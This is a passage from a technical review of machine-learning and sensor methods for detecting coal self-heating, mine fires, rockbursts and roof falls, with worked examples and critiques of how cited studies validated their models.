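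Bajic and colleagues tested different minimums on three months of data from each of two Australian mines. They counted a ratio above 0.4 as valid only if the carbon monoxide concentration, or the amount flowing per minute, had also risen significantly. In real-time sensor data from one mine, a minimum of 0.2 points removed all the suspected false triggers and kept 99.9 percent of the normal readings. At the other mine, which drew its samples through tubes, the same minimum would have removed every valid trigger from an episode with more than 30 alarms. A minimum of 0.1 points kept 89 percent of the valid triggers and still removed all the false ones.

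The filter therefore has to suit the location and the instrument. A rise in carbon monoxide can make an alarm "valid" without confirming that there is hot coal. A model that uses Graham's ratio should also receive the oxygen deficiency as an input, so that it can learn when to give the ratio less weight.

Trigger levels vary even more between coals and tests. In *Experiment Study on Multi Parameters Prediction Indexes of Coal Spontaneous Combustion*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2014) simulated air leakage and heat build-up in Dafosi coal. They classed ratios below 3 as ordinary oxidation, 3 to 6 as accelerating oxidation and above 6 as intense oxidation. The upper limit of the mildest stage is more than seven times the Queensland trigger. One likely reason is that all the air in such a rig passes through heating coal, whereas in a goaf much of the oxygen reacts with cool coal that gives off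 little carbon monoxide.

### Estimating the temperature of hidden coal

Engineers usually can't put a thermometer in the hottest part of a goaf, so researchers train models to estimate coal temperature from gas readings. Most of the training data come from oven tests. A technician crushes a coal sample, heats it gradually while blowing air through it, and measures the gases leaving the oven at each temperature.

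*Prediction model for spontaneous combustion temperature of coal based on PSO-XGBoost algorithm* uses 381 sets of readings from nine coals. The model's inputs are five gas concentrations, including carbon monoxide, oxygen and ethylene, and five ratios between gases. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers used four-fifths of the data for training and the rest for testing. If a split like this puts readings from the same heating run in both parts, the test is easy, because a model trained on readings at 90 and 110°C can estimate 100°C by interpolation.

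Predicting the temperature of a coal that the model wasn't trained on is a harder test. In *Temperature prediction model for coal spontaneous combustion*, Yang, Hu and colleagues trained a support vector model on laboratory data and then tested it on coal from an opencast mine in Shanxi. The average error was 4.9°C, small enough to distinguish coal at 50°C from coal at 100°C. But the new readings also came from a laboratory heating test, so the result shows that the model can transfer to another coal but doesn't show whether it would work in a mine.

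A goaf differs from an oven mainly in how the gas reaches the sensor. Suppose a heating leaks 0.1 cubic metres of air per second, with 200 parts per million of carbon monoxide and an oxygen deficiency of 5 percentage points, giving a Graham's ratio of 0.4. Once the leak joins an airflow of 20 cubic metres per second, it raises carbon monoxide by only 1 part per million and lowers oxygen by about 0.025 percentage points, which is far less than the analyser's tolerance. The training data for a model built on undiluted oven gas contain no such readings. The gas may also take hours to reach the sampling point, and it mixes with gas from cooler coal on the way.

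A direct test of whether a model trained on oven data works in a goaf would compare its estimates with temperatures measured there, without refitting it. Zhan and colleagues come close to this with a random forest that had an average error below 2.39 percent on furnace data and 1.8 percent on mine data. However, they describe the second figure as coming from the "testing stage", which suggests that they split the mine data into training and test sets and refitted the model. If so, the result supports training on mine data rather than using an oven-trained model in the goaf.

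Models trained on data from goafs don't have to be transferred to them, but the data usually cover a narrow range of temperatures. *Random forest method for predicting coal spontaneous combustion in gob* uses long-term temperature and gas measurements from the Dafosi goaf. A neural network overfitted, matching the training data extremely well but making large errors on the test data. The random forest performed well with default settings, and the researchers also applied the method at other mines.

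The Gansu study used 151 daily averages from one goaf. Its best model accounted for 92.8 percent of the variation in temperature (R² = 0.928) in five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests the model on each in turn after training on the other four. If the parts mixed days from throughout the five months, the model could partly infer a day's temperature from readings on the days before and after, whereas a live system has no readings from later days.

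A high R² over a range of about three degrees also doesn't show much about whether the model could detect coal at 80°C, and a random forest trained on these data could never predict a temperature that high. Methane in the goaf pipe was the most important input, although coal oxidation isn't its main source. Methane and temperature may simply have followed the same trend as the face advanced. A change in gas drainage could end that relation and make the temperature estimate wrong, even if the coal stayed the same.

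*Data on analysis of temperature inversion during spontaneous combustion of coal* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2019) provides oven results for three types of coal and gas data from a goaf. Researchers can use such data to check whether an index behaves the same way in the oven and in the goaf. For now, mine operators have better reason to trust a steady rise in the estimated temperature than its exact value.

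### Alarms from diesel exhaust, welding and blasting

Morrow and Litton counted the alarms given by smoke detectors beside conveyor belts at nine US coal mines in 1990 and early 1991. The detectors gave 626 alarms in a total of 340 weeks of service.

| Cause | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Diesel exhaust | 572 |
| Friction or seized rollers | 20 |
| Welding and cutting | 17 |
| Spreading rock dust | 11 |
| Dust build-up in the detector | 6 |

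Only 20 alarms had a cause that could have developed into a fire, a precision of 3 percent. Excluding the diesel alarms would have raised the precision to 37 percent. Seventeen of the 20 came from a single mine that used no diesel equipment, so the overall figure is a poor guide to any particular mine.

Most of the diesel alarms came from one of two detectors in the same belt tunnel at the McClure mine. That detector measured how smoke particles reduced an electric current in a small chamber, and diesel exhaust set it off 486 times. The other measured light scattered by the particles, and exhaust set it off twice. The first type generally responds more strongly to very fine particles, which are plentiful in exhaust. Replacing it with the second type would have removed nearly all the nuisance alarms without machine learning, but neither detector was exposed to a real fire there, so the comparison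 doesn't show which would have detected more fires.

Exhaust also causes nuisance alarms in carbon monoxide sensors, and crews can learn to ignore warnings as a result. Francart, in *Evaluation of Discriminating Fire Sensors in Two Underground Coal Mines*, reports that some operators had raised their alert and alarm levels as high as 25 and 30 parts per million. Higher levels reduce nuisance alarms, but a fire must grow larger before the alarm sounds.

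Blasting also releases carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. Morrow and Litton's count has no category for blasting, so the table doesn't show how often it causes alarms. Mine operators know when they fire explosives, and software could use those times to interpret a rise in carbon monoxide soon afterwards. The software shouldn't simply switch the alarm off, because a blast can start a fire.

### Using nitric oxide to correct for exhaust

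Diesel engines emit nitric oxide as well as carbon monoxide, while the early fires of interest here emit little or none. A discriminating sensor measures both gases and subtracts the carbon monoxide that the engine probably produced. In simplified form,

corrected CO = CO − r × NO

where r is the usual ratio of carbon monoxide to nitric oxide in the exhaust. In one event, Franks, Friel and colleagues, in *In-mine evaluation of smart mine fire sensor*, recorded 11 parts per million of carbon monoxide and 20 of nitric oxide. The sensor gave a corrected value of 0.98, equivalent to an r of about 0.5. An uncorrected sensor could have given a fire alarm.

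*Evaluation of a Nitric-Oxide-Compensated Carbon Monoxide Fire Sensor*, by Litton, Conti and colleagues, describes two large-scale tests in which the US Bureau of Mines tried a prototype on small coal fires burning in diesel exhaust. Francart cites this work as evidence that the correction suppresses the signal from exhaust while the sensor still responds reliably to fire.

He then monitored three shifts at each of two working mines. At Mine A, the correction allowed the alert level to drop from 15 to 8 parts per million, and the number of alerts fell from 22 to 6. The text gives this as a reduction of 81 percent, but these counts imply 73 percent. At Mine B, the alert level dropped from 15 to 9 parts per million, but the number of alerts fell only from 9 to 8. The lower level is still an improvement because a fire would reach it sooner.

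The ratio varies between engines and with an engine's speed and load. In Francart's records, the corrected reading fell to zero as a tractor passed but still peaked for a diesel scoop. In one documented event, welding fumes contained no detectable nitric oxide, so the correction left their carbon monoxide almost unchanged. Francart also found that the computer had swapped the labels of two sensors, attributing intake readings to the return airway and vice versa. That error would have sent a crew to the wrong place even with the exhaust correction.

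### A neural network trained on mine fires

Measuring smoke as well makes it easier to tell a fire from exhaust. Researchers at NIOSH combined a carbon monoxide cell, an infrared beam that smoke dims, and two metal-oxide sensors. Hydrocarbons from a fire lower the electrical resistance of both metal-oxide sensors, but nitric oxide from exhaust raises the resistance of one of them. Exhaust therefore tends to raise carbon monoxide and that sensor's resistance while hardly dimming the beam. A smoky fire also raises carbon monoxide, but it lowers the sensor's resistance and dims the beam.

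The neural network took three of the sensor readings and two combinations of readings as its inputs. It passed them through layers of 20 and 10 units to produce three scores, for clean air, exhaust alone, and fire with or without exhaust. A softmax function turned the scores s into probabilities:

p(fire) = e^(s_fire) / (e^(s_clean) + e^(s_exhaust) + e^(s_fire))

For example, scores of 0 for clean air, 1 for exhaust and 3 for fire give a fire probability of 0.84. The training set for the version later used in a working mine had 13,190 rows from seven sets of burning experiments. A row was recorded every two seconds, which makes about seven hours of data.

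Neural networks did well in tests at NIOSH's experimental mine. *Neural Network Application to Mine-Fire Diesel-Exhaust Discrimination* reports that one network detected all seven test fires within 9.67 minutes of the first significant change in the metal-oxide readings, with no false alarms in 42,538 samples. However, the 7,679 training samples appear to come from the same experiments, so this is a weak test of how the network would handle an unfamiliar fire. A later version identified 22 of 23 coal, wood and belt fires, according to *Multiple Type Discriminating Mine Fire Sensors* (2003).

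Franks and colleagues then ran the system at the Cumberland mine for 21 months, from September 2004 to June 2006. The carbon monoxide sensors gave 47 alerts or alarms when there was no fire, most likely because of diesel equipment.

| Location | Alerts and alarms without a fire | Correctly dismissed | Not assessable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haulage tunnel | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Belt tunnel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Track tunnel | 29 | 27 | 2 |
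| Total | 47 | 32 | 15 |

The system correctly dismissed all 32 events that the researchers could assess. Of the other 15, 13 occurred while it was malfunctioning and two while staff were setting it up. It was therefore useful in only five of the 18 events in the haulage tunnel. Nobody reported a real fire during the trial, so the results can't show how many fires the system would have missed.

Most of the trouble came from the smoke beam. Passing vehicles shook its screws loose, dust and diesel soot coated its lenses, and the crumbling tunnel wall pushed it out of line. Its signal also varied with the daily air temperature. In the belt tunnel, where the temperature stayed near 16°C, the sensors were much steadier. Even there, the system gave one false fire alarm, which the researchers attributed to dust or an obstruction in the beam, probably while a diesel scoop was clearing spilled coal.

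An alarm required both a fire probability above 0.9 from the network and a beam signal below 80 percent of its usual daily level. Franks and colleagues checked this rule on data from a rail-cutting job at another mine. The network gave a fire probability above 0.9 and carbon monoxide passed 10 parts per million, but the beam signal stayed above the fixed smoke limit, which prevented a nuisance alarm.

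The same rule makes the system poor at detecting self-heating, which may produce carbon monoxide long before visible smoke. The software also recalculated each sensor's normal level every night from 30 minutes of readings. If carbon monoxide rose by half a part per million a day, the system would treat most of the rise as part of the normal level. To detect coal heating in the goaf, a mine would need a separate trend alarm with a longer baseline.

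### Temperature along a fibre-optic cable

Fibre-optic cable can detect heat even if no smoke or gas reaches a sensor. An instrument sends laser pulses along the cable and measures temperature from the light scattered back. Its spatial resolution depends partly on the length of the pulse. A 10-nanosecond pulse is about two metres long in glass, but because the light travels out and back, the instrument can separate points roughly one metre apart. Shorter pulses give finer detail but return less light, which makes the temperature measurements noisier.

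Averaging many pulses reduces the noise but adds delay. If ten seconds of averaging leaves a random error of 1°C, reducing it to 0.5°C takes 40 seconds, and 0.1°C takes nearly 17 minutes. Detecting a belt fire justifies a short average, but in a goaf, where temperatures change over days, the instrument can average for much longer.

Anomaly detection compares the temperature at each metre of cable along a belt with its own history and with neighbouring sections, allowing for whether the belt is running. It can therefore flag a ten-degree rise at one roller without flagging a similar rise along the whole tunnel on a hot day. A fixed limit of, say, 60°C would miss a roller that had warmed its section of cable from 25 to 35°C.

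The number of readings makes false alarms a serious problem. A five-kilometre cable with one reading per metre every minute produces 7.2 million readings a day. If random noise made one in a million look abnormal, the control room would get about seven false alarms a day. Requiring the same metre to look abnormal in two successive scans would remove nearly all of those, but would delay real alarms by a minute. It wouldn't remove alarms with a lasting harmless cause, such as warm air from a newly installed motor.

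In the goaf, the larger delay comes from slow heat conduction through the coal. Heat takes roughly x²/4α to spread a distance x, where α, the thermal diffusivity, is around 10⁻⁷ square metres per second for coal. That is about a month for one metre and four months for two. Air flowing through the broken coal can carry heat much faster, but mostly downstream. No analysis of a cable's readings can detect heating before the heat reaches the cable, so coal a couple of metres to the side may approach ignition while the readings stay normal.

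Crews must lay the fibre-optic cable before the roof collapses. The collection *Simulation Experiment and Modeling of Coal Fires* includes a field application of fibre-optic monitoring to coal self-heating. Gas sampling is still useful alongside the cable because gas from a distant heating can reach a sampling point even when the heat does not.

### Predicting the spread of simulated fires

Once a fire has started, rescuers need to know which tunnels will fill with smoke. Two projects from 2026 trained neural networks to predict this, using fires simulated with the Fire Dynamics Simulator, a program that calculates the flow of heat, smoke and air. Their results do not come from trials in working mines.

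*Neural Network Predicts Mine-Fire Conditions Across Ventilation Networks in Seconds* (Chandrashekar, 2026) describes a model of a mine with 14 connected tunnels, in which researchers simulated 70 fires with different locations and rates of heat release. The neural network uses eight inputs, including the fire's location, its heat output and the time, to predict average carbon monoxide, temperature, visibility and wind speed in every tunnel (56 values in all). A prediction takes about three seconds, compared with dozens of hours for a full simulation.

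The network takes the fire's location and heat output as inputs, so it can't replace a fire detector. In a real emergency, both inputs would be estimates. If a sensor placed the fire in the wrong tunnel, the network could produce a detailed but wrong map of the smoke. The data set contains 70,070 points from just 70 fires, so only a test on entire fires kept out of training would show how well the network handles a new one.

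The Penn State project that Robinson describes deals with lithium-ion battery fires in a simulated room-and-pillar mine, where miners leave columns of rock or coal to hold up the roof. The team trained three deep-learning models to predict temperature, smoke and carbon monoxide under different ventilation conditions. Each model had strengths in different locations and under different airflow changes. In the simulations, more air removed heat and diluted the smoke, but beyond a certain point extra air helped little because it competed with the flow driven by the fire. Some small changes in airflow could also create pockets of toxic air downstream.

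Robinson also mentions giving the models data from a real mine or battery incident and having them simulate the event in the virtual mine, but gives no accuracy figures for this. The researchers hope to use the predictions to control fans and sprinklers automatically. An error could then set a fan to the wrong speed and push smoke into the tunnel the crew is using to escape.

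## Forecasting strong tremors, rockbursts and roof falls

Mines cannot sample the stress in rock the way they sample gas from a goaf, through a tube, so most forecasts of ground failure start from vibrations. Software turns the vibrations into a list of tremors, each with a time, a location and an energy. A forecasting model uses this list, so any error in it carries through to the warning.

*Research progress on microseismic early warning methods of rockburst in coal mines* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary mine tremors, which shake the rock without serious damage, from rockbursts, which violently destroy it. A strong tremor is therefore not necessarily a rockburst. Many of the models below forecast tremors, because mines record far more tremors than rockbursts.

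### Separating cracking rock from blasts and machinery

A common detector, STA/LTA, divides the average signal strength over a short recent window by the average over a longer one. The ratio jumps when a wave arrives, and the detector triggers if it passes a set limit. Suppose the windows are 10 and 100 milliseconds long, the limit is 5 and the background averages 2 units. If a wave lifts the signal to 20 units, the detector triggers about nine milliseconds after the wave arrives. A wave that lifts the signal to only 12 units does not trigger it, because the ratio peaks at 4.

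Blasts and drills also trigger the detector, so the next step is to identify what caused each signal. A blast pushes rock outwards, so the first movement at most sensors is away from the source. When a crack slips, the first movement is away from the source at some sensors and towards it at others. Machinery often vibrates at steady frequencies for minutes at a time. A classifier can learn these differences from labelled recordings. Cao and colleagues describe a network that sorts mine signals into nine types, and a method that converts recordings into pictures and uses an adapted image-recognition network to separate tremors, blasts, drilling and noise.

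Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Research on computational propagation and identification of mine microseismic signals*, trained a network on very weak tremors at the Xieqiao mine in China, where engineers were pumping water into the coal to crack it. The system reported an event when at least four of the 12 recording channels showed a tremor. Every event it reported was real (100 percent precision), but it found only 68 percent of the real events (recall) using the waveforms alone and 72 percent when frequency information was added. The data came from four days at one mine with fairly uniform rock, and the researchers acknowledge that the network may do worse near faults and folds.

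A recall of 72 percent would matter less to a forecast based on tremor counts if it were constant. It probably falls when the shearer is running, because machine noise hides weak tremors. The count could then drop during cutting, just when the load on the rock is changing, and a model might mistake the missed tremors for a real decline in seismic activity.

### Picking the first arrival

Software locates a tremor using the times at which the tremor's fastest wave, the P-wave, reached each sensor. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *High-Precision Coal Mine Microseismic P-Wave Arrival Picking via Physics-Constrained Deep Learning*, trained a network to find these times in two-second recordings from the Zhaozhuang mine in Shanxi. The mine had 48 sensors about 100 metres apart, each taking 1,000 readings a second. For every reading, the network estimates the probability that the P-wave has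 just arrived, and the software takes the time when this probability peaks highest as the arrival time.

The researchers labelled 12,220 recordings by hand and kept a tenth of them for testing. They counted a pick as correct if it fell within 20 milliseconds of the manual one.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Average timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 96.6% | 90.6% | 5.5 ms |
| Energy in a sliding window | 76.4% | 76.4% | 12.6 ms |
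| AR-Picker, which includes STA/LTA | 64.7% | 64.7% | 17.0 ms |

The network was clearly better than both older methods, although the paper's conclusion gives its average error as 6.3 milliseconds instead of 5.5. The averages exclude picks that were more than 100 milliseconds off. The errors also varied widely, with a reported standard deviation of 8.7 milliseconds. Combined with the 5.5-millisecond average, this gives a root mean square error of about 10 milliseconds.

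Weak signals caused the largest errors. In the noisiest group of recordings, the network's median pick was 18 milliseconds late, compared with about 3 milliseconds in the next-noisiest group. A distant sensor usually receives a weaker signal, so its picks are more likely to be late.

Qin and colleagues also applied the network, without retraining, to three other mines. Its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), was 98.7 percent at Zhengzhuang and 94.5 percent at Longwangou, but only 23.1 percent at Changping. Changping had more noise, and its system took 2,000 readings a second, so each wave spanned twice as many readings as in the training data. Converting the recordings to 1,000 readings a second might have solved part of the problem. The researchers suggest training on several sampling rates but did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the failure was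 due to noise.

### How a late pick changes the location and energy

Each arrival time depends on the distance to the source:

t_i = t_0 + d_i / v

Here t_i is the arrival time at sensor i, t_0 is the time of the tremor, d_i is the distance from the source and v is the wave speed. The three coordinates of the source and t_0 are unknown, so the software needs picks from at least four sensors. It then searches for the location and time that best fit all the picks. If five sensors record a tremor and each has an independent 90.6 percent chance of a correct pick, at least four picks will be correct about 93 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because noise from one machine can affect several sensors at once.

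One late pick of a P-wave's arrival time can misplace a tremor. In a simplified case, sensors A and B are 400 metres apart, and a tremor occurs on the line between them, 100 metres from A. At a wave speed of 4,000 metres per second, the P-wave reaches A after 25 milliseconds and B after 75. If the pick at B is 18 milliseconds late, the software places the tremor 64 metres from A, an error of 36 metres.

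The location then affects the energy. One common estimate is

E = 4πr²ρv ∫u² dt

where r is the distance to the source, ρ is the rock's density and u is the speed at which the ground moves at the sensor. Suppose the tremor released 60,000 joules. With the wrong distances, sensor A gives about 24,600 joules and sensor B about 75,300. Their average is 49,900, a little below the 50,000-joule warning level used in a major forecasting competition. In this example, the late pick would turn a dangerous period into a safe one in the training data.

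Real systems use more sensors, which reduces the effect of one bad pick but can't correct a wrong wave speed that affects them all. Waves have to travel around the goaf or through its broken rock, and the goaf grows as the face advances. Sensors also locate tremors poorly outside the area they surround. If the tremor in the example had been on the same line but beyond A, the arrival times at A and B would have differed by 100 milliseconds however far away it was. Cao and colleagues report that, partly because of location errors, predicted danger zones are usually more than 100 metres across, which makes it hard to decide where to relieve the stress.

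### The AAIA'16 competition

The AAIA'16 data-mining competition ran from October 2015 to February 2016. *Predicting Dangerous Seismic Events*, by Janusz, Ślęzak and colleagues, describes its data, which came from more than five years of monitoring at 24 working sites in Polish coal mines. Each record summarised 24 hours of readings in 541 numbers. They covered, among other things, the hourly counts and energies of tremors, activity at the busiest geophones, and blasts that crews had set off to relieve stress in the rock.

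The teams had to estimate the probability that tremors in the next eight hours would release more than 50,000 joules in total, about the energy of a one-tonne block falling five metres. One large tremor or several smaller ones could exceed this threshold, so a case could be positive without a rockburst or any damage.

The training set had 133,151 overlapping records from May 2010 to March 2014. The 3,860 test records came from the following 16 months, did not overlap and appeared in random order. Bogucki, Lasek and colleagues (2016) describe the winning entry in *Early Warning System for Seismic Events in Coal Mines Using Machine Learning*. It combined several models trained on different sets of features and had an AUC of 0.939. They added random noise to the working heights so that one model could not identify individual sites from their unusual heights.

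The test was well designed, but the overall AUC overstates how well the models could pick out dangerous shifts at a particular site. The share of training records with the warning label ranged from zero at several sites to about 17 percent at one, so a model can gain a high overall AUC partly by ranking sites with frequent warnings above the others. A manager already knows which sites have frequent warnings and needs to know which shifts will be dangerous. At the site with the most frequent warnings, a group of the top models had an average AUC of only 0.749.

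The AUC also gives no lead time, because the energy could pass the limit one minute or nearly eight hours after the forecast.

### Expert grades and unfamiliar sites

Polish mines already had hazard assessments that graded each site from a (lowest risk) to d (highest). Broadly, the seismic method uses the number and energy of recent tremors, while the seismoacoustic method compares geophone activity with its recent average. A comprehensive assessment combines several kinds of evidence.

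Janusz and colleagues fitted a simple logistic regression to just two of these grades, the seismic and the comprehensive. Its AUC was 0.920, compared with the winner's 0.939, and only 18 of the 106 teams that submitted forecasts did better.

Sixty-four teams had beaten the expert grades on the preliminary test data, where they could see their scores. Janusz and colleagues think many had tuned their models too closely to those scores. One team's AUC fell by 0.174 on the final data.

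The teams' data also included the experts' grades, so the competition measured how much machine learning could add to expert assessment. An AUC of 0.939 doesn't show that a model could replace that assessment. A later paper, *Predicting seismic events in coal mines based on underground sensor measurements* (2017), compares the industry's methods with machine learning on the same data and reports that the organisers' combination of regression models outperformed the other participants' approaches. In the original results, the organisers' entry scored 0.9396, just above the winner's 0.9393.

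Results for individual sites are more mixed. The table compares the average AUC of six top entries from the competition's last phase with that of the expert grades.

| Site | Training records | Top entries | Expert grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 3,839 | 0.749 | 0.685 |
| 599 | 1,196 | 0.871 | 0.802 |
| 793 | 2,346 | 0.947 | 0.887 |
| 149 | 4,248 | 0.901 | 0.931 |
| 490 | 0 | 0.829 | 0.811 |
| 689 | 0 | 0.894 | 0.888 |
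| Average of nine sites with training data | | 0.891 | 0.867 |
| Average of six sites without training data | 0 | 0.949 | 0.940 |

Surprisingly, the models did better on average at sites that were not in their training data, but the small difference between 0.949 and 0.940 is weak evidence that they were better at new sites. The published warning rates for those six sites correspond to only 23 warnings in total, and three of the sites had just one each. At two of these three, both the models and the experts had an AUC of 1.000, which only means that they ranked one dangerous period above all the safe ones.

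In a separate test, Bogucki and colleagues left one site at a time out of training. Across eight sites, the AUC ranged from about 0.6 to 0.999, and even the best models did not exceed 0.9 overall. A mine opening a new face could not tell in advance where in that range a model's AUC would fall.

Past records may mislead a model even at a site included in its training data. At site 765, the average seismic energy per record was 136 joules in the training data and more than 51,000 in the test data. Two other sites supplied about 12 percent of the training records, and none of those records showed any seismic energy. A model trained on them would learn that these sites were safe. Bogucki and colleagues suspected that the data were corrupted and excluded both sites from their final validation tests.

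Janusz and colleagues recommend starting each new site with the expert methods while collecting data. The mine can adjust a model trained elsewhere to local readings and switch to it once its forecasts are more accurate than the experts' grades. This is sensible, though at a site with one warning a year it would take a long time to compare the two convincingly.

### Forecast error and growing fluctuation

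An early-warning model published in *npj Natural Hazards* in 2026 monitors the whole sensor network for changes in behaviour. Chandrashekar (2026), in *Multi-Sensor Model Detects Warning Signals Before Mine Seismic Events*, describes it as "model-free", meaning it needs no detailed physical model of the mine. It combines two signs, a rise in forecast error and growing fluctuation.

The method relies on Takens' embedding theorem. Under certain conditions, a series of successive readings from one sensor can represent the state of a whole system, because everything that influences the sensor leaves a trace in its readings. Many sensors' readings at one moment can also represent that state. The model uses this to convert one into the other:

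F(x_1, x_2, …, x_D) ≈ (y_t, y_(t+1), …, y_(t+L−1))

The researchers use an auto-reservoir neural network to learn F, a function that maps the current readings of D sensors to L successive values of one quantity, most of them still in the future. Most of the network's connections are fixed and training adjusts only the final weights, so it needs much less data than an LSTM.

The model forecasts the next values, converts them back into readings for all the sensors and compares these with the real readings. A significant increase in the root mean square error counts as an anomaly. If the error stayed near 0.2 for a week and then rose to 0.6, for example, the relations among the sensors would have changed, perhaps because cracks had joined up or the shearer had reached harder coal.

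The fluctuation signal comes from the standard deviation of the forecast itself. It is based on critical slowing down, the tendency of some systems to recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change. A simple equation shows why this increases fluctuation:

x_(t+1) = a·x_t + e_t

Here x is the distance from equilibrium, a is the share of that distance that remains after one step, and e is a random disturbance with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of x is σ/√(1 − a²), which is 1.15σ when half of each disturbance remains after one step, 2.29σ when 90 percent remains, and 7.09σ when 99 percent remains. It grows because disturbances of the same size accumulate when the system recovers more slowly.

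The model gives a warning only if a rise in forecast error and a growth in fluctuation occur close together, and the later signal sets the warning time. If the forecast error rises at 06:00, fluctuation grows at 09:00 and a strong tremor follows at 10:00, the lead time is one hour, although the first sign came four hours ahead. Requiring both signals should reduce false alarms, but the model will miss any tremor that follows only one of them.

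Both signals could also have harmless causes. A change in cutting speed, for example, may alter the relations among sensors and make their readings more variable. A distant tremor might also trigger a burst in highly stressed rock with no gradual loss of stability beforehand. Chandrashekar says the signals "may precede strong seismic activity", which is a much weaker claim than reporting how often warnings succeed. Measuring that rate requires continuous records, including quiet weeks, and a count of the warnings that were not followed by a strong tremor.

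### Grading past rockbursts

Some papers on "short-term rockburst prediction" train a classifier on past cases to grade the severity of others, rather than forecasting from a continuous record. *Approach for Microseismic Monitoring Data-Driven Rockburst Short-Term Prediction Using Deep Feature Extraction* (2025) uses 119 cases from underground projects in China and other countries. Each case has six numbers: the total count, energy and apparent volume (a measure of the scale of fracturing) of the microseismic events, and the rate at which each total grew. The possible grades are none, slight, moderate and violent.

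The researchers randomly chose 96 cases for training and kept 23 for testing. They added synthetic training cases to balance the grades. Their feature extraction method improved accuracy by 6 percentage points over a benchmark method, a difference of one or two test cases.

The published case counts are also inconsistent, because the four grades add up to 112 cases, not 119. If the seven missing cases had no burst, the test set contained seven no-burst, five slight, two moderate and nine violent cases. Misclassifying one moderate case would then halve the recall for that grade.

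Even perfect accuracy on such a test would not show how reliably the classifier could warn of rockbursts in a working mine. At least two-thirds of the cases in the collection are rockbursts, whereas nearly all shifts in a working mine have none, so even a small error rate on quiet shifts could produce many false alarms. The periods to examine were also chosen in advance, but in a working mine nobody knows whether today's tremors are the last before a burst or part of normal activity. The classifier would have to give a grade every shift, and the mine would have to decide how long each grade remained valid and which area it covered.

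A severity classifier could still help engineers compare a new site with past cases, or decide how much support to install.

### Roof movement, cracking sounds and support loads

A roof fall can kill the person beneath it even if it releases too little energy to register as a strong tremor. Roof-displacement gauges measure the roof's movement directly. Most roofs sag a little after mining and then settle, so the rate of movement matters more than the total. A drop from two millimetres a day to one is usually reassuring, but a rise to four is cause for concern.

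In many materials that fail gradually, the inverse of the speed falls roughly in a straight line as failure approaches:

1/v = A(t_f − t)

Here v is the speed of movement, t_f is the time of failure and A is a constant that engineers fit to the readings. Suppose a roof sags at 2 millimetres per hour at 08:00 and 4 millimetres per hour at 10:00. The inverse speed has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25 hours per millimetre, and a straight line through these two values reaches zero at noon. If the second speed was actually 3 millimetres per hour, the line reaches zero at 14:00. This error of 1 millimetre per hour moves the forecast by two hours, so a crew should treat the forecast as a reason to leave and not rely on the exact time.

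A model can use more readings and update the forecast continuously, but it can't remove the physical limits of measuring roof movement. Thinly layered shale may sag by several centimetres before it falls, while a strong sandstone block bounded by cracks may drop after hardly any movement. A fixed alarm threshold that suits the shale could therefore give no warning in the sandstone. Each gauge also measures only the roof around its own borehole, and a tunnel may be several kilometres long.

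Acoustic sensors detect the high-frequency sounds of small cracks. They may respond before the roof visibly moves, but rock absorbs these frequencies quickly, so each sensor covers only a small area. Drilling and falling fragments can also produce similar sounds. Combining acoustic sensors with instruments that measure roof movement could help, since accelerating movement together with more cracking is stronger evidence than either alone.

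*AET-FRAP* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses acoustic data from rock samples crushed in a laboratory press. Its network forecasts the running total of acoustic energy released, and the system warns when the shape of the forecast changes abruptly. With one method of preparing the data, the network accounted for 99.88 percent of the variation in total energy. But a running total is easy to forecast because it never falls and each new crack usually adds little to it.

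The laboratory test also makes false alarms almost impossible to assess. The press keeps increasing the load until the sample breaks, so failure eventually follows every warning. A mine roof may crack for an hour, shift its load onto a pillar or a row of bolts, and then stand for years. To estimate a false alarm rate, researchers need recordings of roofs that cracked but did not fall.

The hydraulic supports on longwalls are another source of data. As the face advances, strong rock can overhang the goaf behind the supports. When it breaks, part of its weight comes down on the supports and raises the pressure in their legs. Engineers call this roof weighting, and it often recurs at fairly regular distances. One simple rule identifies a weighting when the load is more than one standard deviation above its average. With an average pressure of 30 megapascals and a standard deviation of 4, the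 limit would be 34.

Chandrashekar (2026), in *New Algorithm Automates Roof-Weighting Analysis in Underground Coal Mines*, reports a data-driven method that could reduce the need to interpret roof-weighting records by hand. Such analysis could help a mine prepare for the next weighting. If weightings recur every 20 metres of advance and the face advances 8 metres a day, the next is due about two and a half days after the last. But weighting is a normal part of longwall mining, and the supports usually carry the load. A system that identifies every weighting correctly may still miss a fall in the unsupported gap between the supports and the coal, or in a tunnel far from the face.

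Field tests of roof warnings are hard to interpret because a mine normally installs more bolts or closes the area when a gauge shows rapid movement. Gas drainage before a suspected outburst creates the same problem. A mine could learn more by continuing to record movement in closed areas, where a fall would harm nobody.

### The dispute over predicting individual rockbursts

Researchers broadly agree that some parts of a mine are more prone to rockbursts than others, but they disagree about whether monitoring can show that a particular burst is about to happen.

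Prediction may be possible because small cracks grow and join before a large rock failure, and each one can release a detectable vibration. Cao and colleagues reproduce two risk maps from a mine in Inner Mongolia. The forecast for 21 March showed no danger, while the one for 27 March showed strong danger near the location of a burst. A useful system should do this, but two maps can't show how often it rated an area as dangerous and no burst followed.

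The same research also found that when the deep-learning model relied only on statistical patterns, without a physical measure of energy, its accuracy on high-energy events fell sharply and it missed some of them. Adding physical measures may help, because a network trained mostly on small tremors has few examples of how large ones develop.

Rockburst precursors are less consistent than a few successful cases suggest. *Approach for Microseismic Monitoring Data-Driven Rockburst Short-Term Prediction Using Deep Feature Extraction* notes that earlier researchers proposed both drastic changes in microseismic activity and quiet periods as signs of danger. Both may be real precursors, in different kinds of rock. But if either a surge or a lull counts as a precursor, an analyst looking back over several weeks will find one for almost any burst. A proposed precursor can be tested only if researchers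 specify the pattern, the area and the time limit before the burst occurs.

Sceptics also point to the trigger. According to one theory that Cao and colleagues describe, a burst occurs when

σ_static + σ_dynamic ≥ σ_min

Static stress comes from the weight of the ground and the layout of the mine, and dynamic stress comes from a passing tremor. A rockburst occurs only if the two together reach the minimum stress that makes the rock fail. Engineers can estimate the static stress and find areas close to that limit. The dynamic stress may come from a fault that slips hundreds of metres away, so predicting when the rock will burst also requires predicting that slip.

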